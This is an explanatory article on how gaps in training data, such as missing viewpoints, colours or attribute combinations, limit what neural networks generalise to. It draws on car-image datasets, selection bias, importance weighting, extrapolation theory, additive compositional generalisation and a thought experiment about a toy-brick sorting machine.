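# How gaps in training data limit what neural networks generalise to

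## What a training set leaves out

Generalisation is a trained model's ability to give correct answers on inputs that were not in its training data. Neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights, would be of little use without it, because developers can train them on only a sample of the inputs they will receive. Every sample has gaps. Some are small and scattered, while others exclude a whole kind of variation, such as every view of an object from behind or every example in one colour. Whether a network generalises across these larger gaps matters a good deal when it is used to interpret X-rays or steer a car. Most of the research concerns images, where geometry and optics let researchers state fairly exactly what a training set omits.

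### Training, testing and the same-distribution assumption

A program that names the model of a car from a photograph is an image classifier, a function that maps a grid of pixel values to one label from a fixed list. To build it, a developer collects photographs, labels each one correctly and feeds them to a neural network in batches. After each batch, the training algorithm measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the difference. After many passes through the training photographs, the network labels almost all of them correctly.

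Success on the training photographs means little by itself, because a large network can memorise them. *Generalization*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, compares this to a student who memorises the answers to past exam papers and may freeze at a new question. So the developer keeps some labelled photographs out of training as a test set and counts the network's errors on them.

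The statistical reasoning behind the test assumes that every photograph, in training and in testing, is an independent draw from one probability distribution P over labelled pictures. The generalisation error is the expected error on a fresh draw from P. No one can compute it exactly, because P is unknown, but the test error estimates it well. With 10,000 independent test photographs, Hoeffding's inequality puts the estimate within 1.4 percentage points of the true figure at least 95% of the time, whatever the network's internal structure.

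The usual promise of generalisation assumes that the training data and the data the network meets later come from the same distribution. Textbooks abbreviate this assumption to IID, for "independent and identically distributed". Dive into Deep Learning warns that if the later data come from a different distribution, nothing follows about the network's performance without a further assumption about how the two distributions are related. A lecturer in an MIT OpenCourseWare deep learning course says the assumption that the two distributions match is "never true in the real world".

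*A Large-Scale Car Dataset for Fine-Grained Categorization and Verification* (2015) introduced CompCars, which includes 44,481 surveillance-camera pictures of cars, all seen from the front. *Improving Vehicle Re-Identification using CNN Latent Spaces* (2019) divided these pictures into a training set and a test set, with the same 281 car models in both, and tuned a network on the training set. A low error on such a test set would be good evidence that the network can name a car from the front, but no evidence that it can name the same car from the back, because the test pictures came from the same cameras as the training pictures and also show only the fronts of cars.

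Suppose the network gets 2% of front views wrong, and half of the cars it meets in use show some other side. Its overall error is then half of 2% plus half of its error rate on the other views. The test set doesn't measure that second rate, which could be anything from 0% to 100%, so the overall error could be anywhere from 1% to 51%. Testing on ten times as many pictures from the same cameras would estimate the 2% more precisely but leave that range almost exactly as wide.

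*Data Matters* (Marcu, 2023) describes a medical case with a large hidden error. Rueckel and colleagues had examined networks that detect a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. Doctors treat the condition by inserting a tube into the chest, and the great majority of positive scans in both the training and test data came from patients who already had one. The researchers tested a network with good reported performance on patients who had the condition but no tube yet. It detected a collapsed lung only where marks of a tube were present. In effect, the network had learned to recognise the treatment, which earned it good scores on a test set from the same source.

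### Names for the gaps

A system's domain is the full range of inputs it has to handle. An attribute is a way those inputs vary, and a value is one setting of an attribute. For example, viewpoint is an attribute of car photographs, and the web-sourced part of CompCars has labels for five values of it: front, rear, side, front-side and rear-side. A coverage gap is any part of the domain with no training examples, or with too few to learn from.

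The surveillance pictures have missing values, since they never show the other four viewpoints. Suppose the collector adds side views, all from the depot of a taxi firm whose cars are white. The training set now includes side views, and it includes red cars seen from the front, but it has no picture of a red car from the side. This missing combination leaves the network with more relevant examples to learn from than a missing value does, because both ingredients appear somewhere in the training data. Under-representation is the milder case in which examples exist but are scarce, such as thirty rear views among forty thousand pictures. No fixed number separates scarce from sufficient, because the threshold depends on the network and the difficulty of the task.

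The effect of a gap also depends on whether the missing value is an answer the network must give. A network trained without rear views of cars could in principle still identify a car's model from behind, even with no representation of "rear". But if it must report the viewpoint, it has had no example of the answer "rear".

Gaps in training data mostly come from how people collect the examples. This can cause what epidemiologists call selection bias, where the chosen examples give a different result from the one the whole population would have given. Tsotsos and Luo (2021) apply the term to images in *Probing the Effect of Selection Bias on Generalization*.

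Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, reports on household interviews with 2,784 people, 257 of whom had been in hospital during the previous six months. In the whole group, people with a respiratory disease had almost the same odds of a bone or joint disease as everybody else (odds ratio 1.06). Among the hospital patients, the ratio was 4.06. A researcher who sampled only in hospitals would have found a strong link between two almost unrelated conditions, and a larger hospital sample would have made the false link look more certain. For another pair of conditions, hospital sampling lowered the ratio from 1.89 to 0.37, so a researcher cannot guess the direction of the error in advance.

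Whether a dataset is biased in this sense depends on the domain where it is used. The surveillance part of CompCars consists of front views, so it has no viewpoint gap for a toll gate camera that photographs only the fronts of cars, but it is badly biased for a system that watches a car park.

### Turning a car, and going between or beyond

Developers can create some missing views from the pictures they already have, but not others. If a surveillance camera slips on its mount and hangs at an angle, the cars in its pictures tilt. In this kind of rotation, called in-plane, the object turns within the flat image and no new surface comes into view. A developer can produce the same effect by rotating existing pictures. If the car itself turns so that the camera sees its side, the rotation is out-of-plane. The grille disappears and the doors come into view, but a developer can't recover the shape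 of the rear door by rearranging the pixels of the front view.

Tsotsos and Luo use a cube to illustrate the second kind. Depending on where the viewer stands, a cube has 26 distinct appearances: six with one face visible, twelve with two and eight with three. Each change from one appearance to the next reveals a face or hides one.

Experience with other cars may still help. If the network has seen hundreds of other car models from the side, it lacks only the combination of this model and that view, and some pattern in how the fronts of cars relate to their sides might carry over. A network that has seen only front views, with no earlier training on other pictures, has had no chance to learn any such pattern.

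When an attribute has a natural order, a missing value can lie between the trained values or beyond them. If the viewpoint on a car is measured as an angle from the front, a network trained at 0 and 40 degrees has to interpolate at 20 degrees and extrapolate at 70. Even interpolation can involve features missing from the training data. The side view, at 90 degrees, lies between the front at 0 and the rear at 180, but it shows surfaces that neither of them shows. Colour has no single natural order, so the two terms apply only after someone has chosen a scale such as hue. The distinction is even less sharp for whole distributions, and Marcu points out that there is no clear threshold at which training and test data differ enough for the problem to count as extrapolation.

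### Why gaps are unavoidable

Training sets have gaps partly because there are so many possible pictures. Counting every arrangement of pixels exaggerates the number, since nearly all of them look like noise. In *The Number of All Possible Meaningful or Discernible Pictures*, Pavlidis (2009) therefore looked for a lower bound on the number of pictures that people can tell apart. He divided an image into a grid of blocks, each either empty or filled with a small picture of a sea creature, which gave five possibilities per block. A program then displayed two grids side by side that differed in a single block. With 36 blocks, people found the difference in about six seconds. Since people can distinguish even the most similar grids, there are at least 5 to the power 36 discernible images, or about 1.5 × 10^25.

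ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, held 14,197,122 images in April 2010. Tsotsos and Luo observe that this is smaller than the bound on the number of boards by a factor of about 10^18. The bound is also low. With 81 blocks there are more than 10^56 boards, and people still needed less than 30 seconds.

The count shows that no collection can include every possible image, but not that a given collection is unrepresentative, let alone that a network trained on it will fail. Pollsters can describe millions of voters from a thousand interviews because of how they draw the sample, and the fraction of voters they interview hardly matters. Pavlidis concludes only that a large set is not guaranteed to be representative.

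His boards also show why the raw number is a poor guide to what a network needs, because which values are absent can matter far more than how many images are. Five boards are enough to show every possible content in each of the 36 positions. A network that learned from them to read each block separately could describe all 10^25 boards, though a real network might not learn to read them that way, which is the difficulty with missing combinations. If one sea creature were left out of the training data, there would still be 4 to the power 36 possible boards, roughly 5 × 10^21, but even a training set with all of them would contain no picture of that creature.

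Narrowing the domain helps, but many combinations remain because each attribute multiplies their number. The surveillance pictures include 281 models. Even with coarse categories, combining these models with five viewpoints, ten colours, ten lighting conditions and five kinds of weather gives 702,500 possibilities. The 44,481 pictures could cover at most about 6% of them.

The way people collect data makes the gaps larger and less random. Sackett catalogued biases in medical research, including 22 in the choice of study sample, and several have a clear counterpart in image collection. "Diagnostic access bias" arises because access to the procedures that would label people as ill varies with place, time and money. Similarly, a surveillance collection includes only the cars that pass the camera, and shows only the side of each car that faces it. "Popularity bias" arises when interest in a condition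 influences which patients a clinic admits. Tsotsos and Luo suggest that prizes, competitions and funding likewise favour some types of picture over others. They also compare "diagnostic purity bias", the exclusion of patients who have a second illness, to many researchers' preference for objects that stand out clearly from their background, with no clutter and nothing in the way. Early comparisons of well-known image collections found that each had recognisable tendencies of its own.

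A careful collector could correct for any of these after noticing it. But nobody has a complete list of the attributes that define a domain such as street scenes, and a value that never varies is easy to overlook. Tsotsos and Luo imagine a large set of outdoor photographs all taken on clear days at about nine in the morning. The objects and scenes might vary widely, but the sun would always be in the same place. Datasets do not usually record the position of the light, so inspecting the labels would not reveal the problem. The surveillance pictures in CompCars all share one viewpoint, and their labels give the model and colour of each car but not the viewpoint.

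### The question to be tested

Training sets will have gaps, so it matters how networks handle the missing cases. Researchers can test this by deliberately withholding a value from the training set and measuring two kinds of accuracy. Control accuracy is accuracy on new images that also lack that value, just as an ordinary test set shares its training set's gaps. Held-out accuracy is accuracy on images that have the withheld value.

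How well a network must handle cases missing from its training data depends on the task. A network trained only on the fronts of cars might identify 80% of them correctly from behind, which would be remarkable but not accurate enough for issuing speeding fines. Each task has an error tolerance, the highest error rate at which the system is still acceptable. Tsotsos and Luo included this requirement when they asked whether a network trained without some value of an attribute can handle the full domain at the accuracy the task requires. They posed the question for an imaginary machine that sorts toy bricks, and *Effects of Biases in Geometric and Physics-Based Imaging Attributes on Classification Performance* (2025) extends it to experiments with real classifiers.

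## What theory says about inputs the training data never covers

For any gap in training data, there are functions that agree on every training input and disagree on every input in the gap. For example, two programs that name the model of a car might both be right about every front view. When a car faces away from the camera, one still names the right model, while the other always answers with the first model on its list. Both fit a training set of front views perfectly, and adding more front views, however many, would give no reason to prefer either program.

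### What decides the answer inside a gap

Many functions do equally well on the training data and the usual test, so any guarantee about inputs the training data doesn't cover needs a further assumption. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this problem underspecification.

Adding unlabelled pictures does not remove that need. A developer might have labelled front views of 281 car models and unlabelled rear views, a situation that researchers call domain adaptation. If the rear views were assigned to the 281 models at random, any method would get 1 in 281 of them right on average, an error of 99.6%. This is an average over all possible assignments, so for every method there is some assignment that gives an error at least that high. This holds even if each picture has one correct label that is the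 same in training and in use. The argument rules out a guarantee that holds whatever the rear views turn out to be. It doesn't show that networks will fail on real cars, because their rear views are not random.

One possible assumption limits how fast the right answer can change. Suppose a function depends on a single measurement x, and the data cover values of x below 0 and between 1 and 2. The function's slope ranges from −1 to 2 where there are data, and the developer assumes that it stays in that range everywhere. If the function equals 0 at x = 0 and 2 at x = 1, it must climb at the maximum slope the whole way, so its values throughout the gap are known. If it equals 0.5 at x = 1, its value at the midpoint could be anything from −0.5 to 1. At x = 3, one unit past the last data point, the possible values span 3 units, and the span keeps growing further out. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric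 Statistical Inference* (2024) estimates upper and lower bounds of this kind. The data and the assumption determine the function only where the two bounds meet.

*Engression* (2023) relies on a different assumption, that random noise enters before the nonlinear function instead of after it. So a measurement taken at x reflects the function's value at a point shifted randomly from x. Measurements near the edge of the data therefore carry information about the function slightly past the edge, and larger noise can help with extrapolation.

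Most developers make no explicit assumption of either kind. The training algorithm in effect supplies one, because it reaches some of the tied functions much more readily than others. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh note in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) that networks often show a simplicity bias, which means they favour simple features over more complex and reliable ones. If every square in a training set is red and every circle is blue, a network can name the shape from the colour alone, and may well do so if colour is easier to detect. It will then call a red circle a square. The X-ray network that detected chest tubes instead of collapsed lungs would be another example if a tube is easier to detect than the edge of a lung. The bias helps when the simple rule is the right one, but developers cannot tell from the training data whether it is.

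### Reweighting and the support condition

When part of the domain is scarce in the training data but not absent, there is a standard correction. Let e(x) be 1 if the network is wrong about input x and 0 if it is right. The error on the full domain is the average of e(x), with each input counted in proportion to its probability in use, p_domain(x). Multiplying and dividing by its probability in the training data, p_train(x), gives:

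domain error = Σ p_domain(x) e(x) = Σ p_train(x) w(x) e(x), where w(x) = p_domain(x) / p_train(x)

The last sum is an average over the training distribution, so a developer can estimate it from labelled pictures drawn from that distribution but kept out of training, weighting each error by w(x). This method, called importance weighting, assumes that the correct label for a given picture is the same in both settings. It also requires p_train(x) to be above zero wherever p_domain(x) is (the support condition).

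Suppose rear views make up 0.1% of the training distribution but 20% of the pictures the system processes in use. Each rear view gets a weight of 0.2 / 0.001 = 200, and every other picture gets about 0.8. A sample of 10,000 training pictures contains about ten rear views, which account for a fifth of the total weight. A mistake on one of them moves the estimated error by two percentage points. By a common rule of thumb, the 10,000 weighted pictures are only about as informative as 246 equally weighted ones.

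If the share of rear views falls to 0.01%, the weight rises to 2,000 and one picture, on average, represents a fifth of the domain. At 0.001% the weight is 20,000, but nine samples in ten contain no rear view at all. At zero the weight is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by zero. The weighted sum then covers only the other 80% of the domain, and the missing part could add anything from 0 to 20 percentage points to the error. Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) make the same point about training in *Compositional Risk Minimization*. Ordinary training minimises a sum over groups of images, with each group's error multiplied by its share of the training data, so a group with no examples contributes nothing however badly the network handles it.

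Developers also use importance weights during training, hoping the network will learn scarce cases better. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), Byrd and Lipton tested this on several architectures, tasks and datasets, with weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights had a significant effect early in training, but for most ratios the effect faded until the results were indistinguishable from those of unweighted training.

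Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) explain this fading mathematically in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. A large network can eventually classify every training picture correctly. After that, gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, reduces the loss mainly by making correct answers more confident. In the simplest case, a linear classifier, the boundary between two classes settles as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Counting one of those examples 200 times does not change where the boundary settles, although moving the example would.

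Byrd and Lipton found that L2 regularisation, a penalty on large network weights, restored some of the effect of importance weighting, but dropout, another form of regularisation, did not. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) adds that batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network, also partly restores it. The influence of the importance weights therefore depends on settings unrelated to the gap in the training data. A weight of 200 is valid, though noisy, for estimating an error, but it may have little effect on a fully trained network.

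### What networks compute outside their data

Many networks consist largely of units called ReLUs, which pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that as an input moves away from the origin (the point where every input number is zero) in a fixed direction, the output of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained on squared error in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks, the outputs became almost perfectly linear (R² above 0.99) very soon after the inputs left the training range.

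A network trained on y = x² for x between −1 and 1 can fit the curve closely in that range. If it continued past x = 1 in a straight line at the slope it had there, it would predict 5 at x = 3 instead of 9. Xu, Zhang and colleagues observed similar failures for quadratic, cosine and square-root functions.

Continuing in a straight line is correct when the true relation is linear, but their second theorem also requires the training data to cover every direction from the origin. Errors were much larger when one input stayed constant throughout training. Suppose a price equals 2 × size + 3 × age, and every item in the training data has age 1. The formula 2 × size + 3 fits those items equally well but gives the wrong price at age 2. Missing combinations also break the condition, as in the paper's example of a photograph collection where camels appear only in deserts.

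In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that, by contrast, networks' outputs for images and text tended to drift towards a constant as the inputs became less like the training data. This constant was usually close to the best answer a network could give without seeing the input. For a classifier, that answer is the frequency of each label in the training set, so ten equally common classes would each get a probability of about 10%. The tests included rotating digits, adding noise, and giving sketches to networks trained on photographs. The trend appeared across eight datasets and three loss functions.

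Kang and colleagues traced the drift to how signals pass through a network. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds fixed numbers called biases. In a trained network, the matrices respond strongly to a fairly narrow set of patterns, which familiar images produce. An unfamiliar image overlaps less with these patterns, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases dominate. The biases are the same for every image, so the outputs become similar too.

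In some cases the outputs moved away from the constant instead. This happened with digits altered deliberately to fool the classifier, which produced stronger signals than normal digits. It also happened when speckled "impulse" noise was added to photographs given to a network that estimated people's ages. The network gave higher ages as the noise increased, possibly because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same photographs produced the usual drift toward the constant.

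The two patterns describe different ways of leaving the training data. The theorem of Xu, Zhang and colleagues covers inputs that grow along a fixed direction, as when every pixel value doubles. Most of Kang and colleagues' tests use unfamiliar content whose pixel values stay within their normal range. In a ReLU network with no biases, doubling the input doubles the output however strange the picture is, so the signal can fade only if something other than the input's size changes. Linear continuation is therefore the better guide for measurements, such as speed or distance, that go beyond the trained range, and drift towards a constant is better for strange images.

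A photograph of a car from an angle missing from the training data may fit neither description well. The image is still sharp, and the car's wheels and windows can strongly trigger learned features, so the network could still give a confident wrong answer. Kang and colleagues say they cannot yet specify when the drift will occur or how far it will go.

The drift does not produce correct answers either, although it can produce cautious ones. In one task, a network earned 1 point for naming the right class out of ten, lost 4 for naming a wrong one and scored 0 for abstaining. Guessing blindly scores −3.5 on average, so a network trained to predict these rewards drifted towards abstaining as its inputs became stranger. An ordinary classifier had no such default and almost never abstained. The drift also leads away from any label missing from the training set, because that label's frequency there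 is zero.

### When three combinations determine a fourth

For missing combinations there is also a positive result. A network converts an image into a list of numbers, its representation, and the final layer reads the answer from that list. Suppose the representation of a coloured shape is the sum of a colour part and a shape part. Then:

(red, circle) = (red, square) + (blue, circle) − (blue, square)

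If a network represents each image as the sum of a colour part and a shape part, then red square minus blue square plus blue circle equals red circle, because the blue and square parts cancel. Suppose the network uses two numbers per image, and a red square is (5, 2), a blue square is (1, 2) and a blue circle is (1, 7). A red circle is then (5, 7). A final layer that has learned to use the first number for colour and the second for shape will classify it correctly, even if the training set contains no red circles.

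Mahajan and colleagues use the same arithmetic under a more flexible assumption. In their model, the logarithm of an image's probability, given its attributes, is a sum of one term per attribute and a constant. This allows many different images of the same combination. Images of waterbirds over water, landbirds over land and landbirds over water then determine the distribution for waterbirds over land.

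Ordinary training may not use this structure even when it exists. Mahajan and colleagues simulated four overlapping clouds of points, centred on the corners of a square, and left one cloud out of the training data. A classifier trained to predict which cloud a point came from divided the plane into three regions, with none for the missing cloud. When they used the additive structure to work out where the missing cloud should be, they recovered all four regions.

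Proposition 4.1 of Uselis et al. (2025) applies to larger grids, where two attributes have n values each. If the representation is additive, two combinations per value are enough to build a linear classifier that identifies both attributes correctly in all n(n − 2) unseen combinations. With ten colours and ten shapes, 20 seen pairs would be enough to classify the other 80 correctly.

The proposition's second assumption is that the colour and shape parts point in sufficiently different directions (formally, that together they span 2n − 1 dimensions). Otherwise, different pairs could have the same representation. For example, if changing blue to red altered the representation in the same way as changing square to circle, the final layer could not distinguish a red square from a blue circle. The proof also assumes balanced data, with equally many pictures of each seen pair and an even spread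 of unlabelled attributes such as position.

### Why the seen pairs must connect

The proof of Proposition 4.1 uses one pattern of seen pairs, with the colours and shapes each numbered from 1 to n. Each colour appears with the shape of the same number and with the next shape, except that colour n has no next shape and appears with shape 1 instead. The pairs form a closed ring from shape 1 to colour 1, shape 2, colour 2 and eventually back to shape 1. Each pair supplies one equation, so there are 2n equations for 2n unknown parts.

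The proof describes these equations as independent, which is slightly wrong. Adding the same vector to every colour part and subtracting it from every shape part leaves all the sums unchanged. The slip does no harm here, because the shift also cancels in every unseen pair. It does matter when the seen pairs fall into separate blocks:

| | Square | Circle | Triangle | Star |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | seen | seen | unseen | unseen |
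| Blue | seen | seen | unseen | unseen |
| Green | unseen | unseen | seen | seen |
| Yellow | unseen | unseen | seen | seen |

Every colour and every shape appears in two combinations, as the proposition requires. However, adding any nonzero vector to the green and yellow parts and subtracting it from the triangle and star parts changes all eight unseen sums while leaving the eight seen ones the same. The training data therefore do not determine the unseen pairs, even if the representation is perfectly additive. The proposition also needs the set of seen pairs to be connected. Its proof provides such a set, but the proposition does not state this condition.

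Mahajan and colleagues prove the general rule for their own model. Two seen pairs are linked if they share a colour or a shape, and the seen pairs in each connected group determine every combination of that group's colours and shapes. No method can determine any other combinations. Adding one pair, such as a red triangle, would join the two blocks above and determine the other seven unseen pairs. For instance, a green square equals a green triangle plus a red square minus a red triangle.

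Rydel (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*, observed the effect of such a link in simulations. Linear networks learned positions for items in two separate structures from facts about how the items were related. Both structures used the same relations, but nothing fixed the position of one relative to the other. The networks correctly answered, on average, at most one of 80 test questions that spanned both structures. Rydel then added a single linking fact and continued training. The average rose to between 78 and 80, depending on the network's depth, while copies trained for equally long without the link still averaged below one.

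However, the improvement was slow. The shallowest networks typically needed about 24,000 passes through the data to answer 72 of the questions. In 468 of 600 linked runs, the networks also temporarily lost some facts they had learned earlier, and all but one recovered them. A network can thus fail on a combination either because the data do not determine the answer or because training has not yet produced the answer they imply, and it needs new data only in the first case.

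### How much rests on additivity

If additivity holds, very little data is enough. A connected set covering an n-by-n grid can have as few as 2n − 1 pairs. With more attributes, a developer can start from one combination and add one more for each alternative value of each attribute. For the 702,500 combinations of car model, viewpoint, colour, lighting and weather counted in the previous section, this takes 307 combinations. Randomly chosen combinations also work well. By Mahajan and colleagues' formula, about 5,300 of them are enough, with 95% probability, to determine all ten billion combinations of ten attributes with ten values each.

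The car example also shows why additivity is a strong assumption. If it held, the way a network represents the front of one model and the front and rear of another would determine how it represents the first model's rear. But the design of a car's tail lights is not visible from the front. A network could still recognise the car from behind by its proportions or badge, though nothing guarantees this. Additivity is more plausible for colour and shape, since painting a brick red does not change its outline.

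Proposition 4.1 also assumes the additive representation. A real network has to learn one from the same incomplete data. In Uselis and colleagues' training experiments, networks learned strongly additive representations only when the training data covered more than about three quarters of the combinations.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, proved that under certain conditions a network cannot do without additivity. They considered attributes with two values each and linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on a fixed representation. The classifier had to be right about every combination, and to give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it had learned from. This is possible only if the representation is additive and changes in different attributes are at right angles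 to each other. The requirement of identical probabilities is very strict, so a network could fail to meet it and still be accurate enough for many tasks. The pretrained image models they examined were only partly additive.

Other theories allow attributes to interact, so that the effect of one depends on another. *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions* (2026) combines an additive part with an interaction part, and needs the further assumption of monotonicity only for the interaction part. In *Learning by Analogy* (2025), a system can handle "peacock eating rice" if it has already learned the relevant mechanism from an example such as "chicken eating rice". The fewer concepts influence each mechanism, the more likely some training example is to contain what the new case needs.

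These results do not apply to values that never appear in training. The proof in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) assumes that every component of a test input has appeared in training, and Mahajan and colleagues also exclude new values from their problem. If no training picture contains anything green, no equation contains the green part, so the additive model leaves it undetermined.

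## A thought experiment with toy bricks

If a value never appears in training, the training data don't determine the right answers for inputs with that value, but theory alone doesn't quantify the harm. Tsotsos and Luo tried to estimate it by reasoning about a task small enough that they could count every picture. They imagined a perfect network for the task, removed one value from its training set, and asked what would have to be true for the network to perform as well as before.

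### The sorting machine

In the thought experiment, LEGO sells toy bricks to order. One customer wants 10,000 bricks in a single colour, in any shape. Another wants flat pieces with fewer than twelve studs, the round bumps on top. Loose bricks pass under a camera on a conveyor belt, 600 a second, and a neural network recognises each one so that a machine can drop it into the right bin. The camera points straight down, the lighting never changes and no brick overlaps another.

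Tsotsos and Luo assume that a brick can rest on the belt in three stable poses on average, such as upright, upside down or on its side. In each pose, it can point in any of 72 directions, spaced five degrees apart. A 2008 Gizmodo article by Diaz put the number of different pieces at 6,800, counting each colour separately. That makes 3 × 6,800 × 72 = 1,468,800 possible pictures. They also assume that the six staple colours (red, yellow, blue, green, black and white) are equally common, which implies about 1,133 shapes.

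The same article reported that 18 in every million bricks fail the company's quality standards, and Tsotsos and Luo allow the sorter the same error rate, 0.000018. That is 26 mistakes over the full set of pictures, and about one wrong brick every minute and a half on the belt.

The size of the domain depends on which catalogue of bricks is used. Tsotsos and Luo describe shapes using a set of labels for storage boxes, which lists 520 types, fewer than half of the 1,133 that the production figures imply. The dataset in *DailyBrick* (2026), which is about generating building instructions, has 25,406 types of part. The choice of catalogue doesn't matter for colour, pose and orientation, since leaving out one of six colours removes a sixth of the pictures however many shapes there are. But it does matter for counting shapes, because Tsotsos and Luo then take some numbers from the storage-box labels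 and some from the production figures.

### Reasoning backwards

The argument combines proof by contradiction with backcasting, a planning method that starts from a desired future and works back to the steps needed to reach it. It begins with a network that meets the tolerance after training on all 1,468,800 pictures, perhaps by memorising them. Tsotsos and Luo then wipe the network and retrain it without, say, any yellow bricks. They suppose that it still meets the tolerance and work out what this would require. If that is impossible, the retrained network cannot meet the tolerance.

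In each case they add the error caused by the gap to the error of the original network. The added part is a product of two factors:

added error = (share of the domain in the gap) × (error rate inside the gap)

Counting gives the gap's share but not the error rate inside it, which depends on what a trained network does with pictures unlike those it has learned from. Tsotsos and Luo therefore have to argue for an error rate, and in most cases they assume 100% for some or all of the gap.

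They also write each result as an upper limit. With yellow missing, for example, the error is "less than 0.166685". An error of zero is also less than 0.166685, so an upper limit cannot contradict the assumption that the network meets the tolerance. For the proof to work, the reasoning about colour or shape must show that the network will get more than 26 pictures wrong.

Even a network trained on every picture would confuse some LEGO pieces. LEGO's flat pieces, called plates, are a third of the height of an ordinary brick, and a camera looking straight down cannot capture height. An upright plate with two rows of four studs therefore looks the same as an upright brick with the same stud layout. (Perspective would make the brick look slightly larger, but Tsotsos and Luo assume a camera arrangement that removes perspective.) The network's error rate on an order for plates would be far higher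 than 18 in a million. Tsotsos and Luo mention that some bricks have ambiguous views but still assume a perfect network. A second camera at the side would fix this, and the five gaps can still be examined by assuming that something like it is in place.

### A missing colour

Suppose the training set has no yellow bricks. Tsotsos and Luo argue that the network could not construct yellow from the five other colours it has learned, even though most objects that aren't yellow reflect a little yellow light. Their reason is that yellow is a primary colour, which no mixture of other colours can produce. They treat red and blue the same way. Green is a mixture of blue and yellow, and they count black and white as mixtures too, so they allow that a network might construct those three. They estimate that leaving out red, blue or yellow adds an error of one sixth (0.1667), and that leaving out green,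 black or white adds none.

Red, yellow and blue are the traditional primaries for mixing paint. A camera records the amounts of red, green and blue light at each pixel, and in those terms yellow is a high red value plus a high green value. Tsotsos and Luo describe a yellow brick in exactly this way themselves, and they note that yellow things such as lemon skin reflect strongly across the red and green parts of the spectrum. Their list of mixtures takes its recipe for green from paint and its recipe for white from light. They also discuss printing inks, for which red and blue are mixtures as well. The colours that count as irreplaceable change with the system:

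| Colour left out | Paint | Light, as a camera records it | Printing ink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | primary | primary | magenta + yellow |
| Yellow | primary | red + green | primary |
| Blue | primary | primary | cyan + magenta |
| Green | blue + yellow | primary | cyan + yellow |
| Black | red + yellow + blue | no light | all three inks, roughly |
| White | no mixture gives it | red + green + blue | no ink |

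It is hard to see why mixing should decide whether a network can cope with a colour missing from its training data. The camera might record a yellow brick as 0.9 red, 0.8 green and 0.1 blue, so nothing about the brick is missing from the input, and training on red, green and white bricks has already given the network weights that respond to all three numbers. If mixing did decide it, a network that works from camera values should cope without yellow and fail without green, which is the reverse of the published estimate.

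The more likely obstacle is at the output. To sort by colour, the network needs an output for "yellow", and Tsotsos and Luo stipulate that it keeps one even when no training picture is yellow. They concede that this "may seem worrisome" and call it part of the imagination of the experiment. A typical classifier gives every colour a score, and after each picture the training algorithm raises the score of the correct colour and lowers the others. Yellow is never the correct colour, so every training picture lowers its score. If the network is then shown a yellow brick, it will most likely classify it as red, green or white.

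This argument does not depend on primary colours, so it applies equally to a network trained without green, black or white. The estimate that those three gaps add no error is unsupported. Any of the six gaps could add an error of at most one sixth.

It adds that much only if every order specifies a colour. Someone who wants all the plates with a single row of four studs doesn't care about colour, and a yellow plate has the same edges as a red one. If the bricks are treated as line drawings, as Tsotsos and Luo treat them when discussing shape, a missing colour wouldn't affect such an order. A designer could also have the network report a hue, a position on the colour circle, instead of a name. Yellow lies between red and green on that circle, so the network would have to interpolate instead of producing a label it was never trained on. Tsotsos and Luo come close to this when they suggest that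 a different colour encoding might lead to different generalisation.

### A missing size and a missing orientation

Tsotsos and Luo measure size by the number of studs, which runs from 1 to 54 in their catalogue. Spreading the 1,133 shapes evenly over 54 counts gives 21 shapes per count. If the network gets all 21 wrong, the added error is 21/1,130, or 0.0186 (they round the number of shapes down). They suggest that the network might recognise a straight row of four studs by combining features learned from rows of one, two and three, which look similar. But LEGO makes four-stud pieces in many other forms, and they doubt that this would work for all of them.

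The even spread is a simplification. The simple bricks with a single row of studs come in lengths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 16, so some stud counts must include many more shapes than others. How much a mistake matters also depends on the request. One of the paper's sample requests is for yellow bricks with fewer than six studs, so a network that had never seen a brick with four studs and classified it as having three would still put it in the right bin.

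Tsotsos and Luo estimate that a missing orientation in the plane of the belt adds no error. A developer can rotate pictures from the other 71 orientations to fill the gap, and because the camera looks straight down, the rotated pictures show everything that real ones would. This is the soundest of the five cases, but it leaves open whether a network would generalise to the missing orientation without the rotated pictures. Rotating a picture also rotates the direction of the light in it, as they mention later in the paper, though this hardly matters on a belt with almost no shadows.

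For many bricks, deleting one picture may leave no gap to repair. A rectangular brick looks the same after half a turn, so deleting its picture at 0 degrees leaves an identical one at 180. The training set loses that view only if both pictures are removed, as in Tsotsos and Luo's example of leaving out every brick whose long side runs parallel to the belt. This symmetry also makes many of the 1,468,800 pictures indistinguishable from others in the set.

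### A missing pose

Tsotsos and Luo estimate the effect of a missing pose using aspect graphs, an older tool of computer vision. Each point on an imaginary sphere around an object is a direction from which to view it. A small change of direction usually alters the proportions of the picture but not which faces and edges are visible. At certain boundaries, a face appears or disappears. These boundaries divide the sphere into regions, and all the views within one region form an aspect. The aspect graph has a node for every aspect and a link between each pair of neighbours. Bowyer and Dyer (1990), in *Aspect graphs*, describe it as a complete list of an object's distinct views, given a model of where the viewer can be and a definition of "distinct".

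The 26 appearances of a cube counted earlier are called its aspects. Suppose the underside never faces the camera in training. The training set then lacks the view of the underside alone, the four views that show it with one neighbouring face, and the four that show it with two. That is 9 of the 26 aspects, or 35%. Tsotsos and Luo infer that if all viewpoints are equally likely, about a third of the views of the brick would lead to errors.

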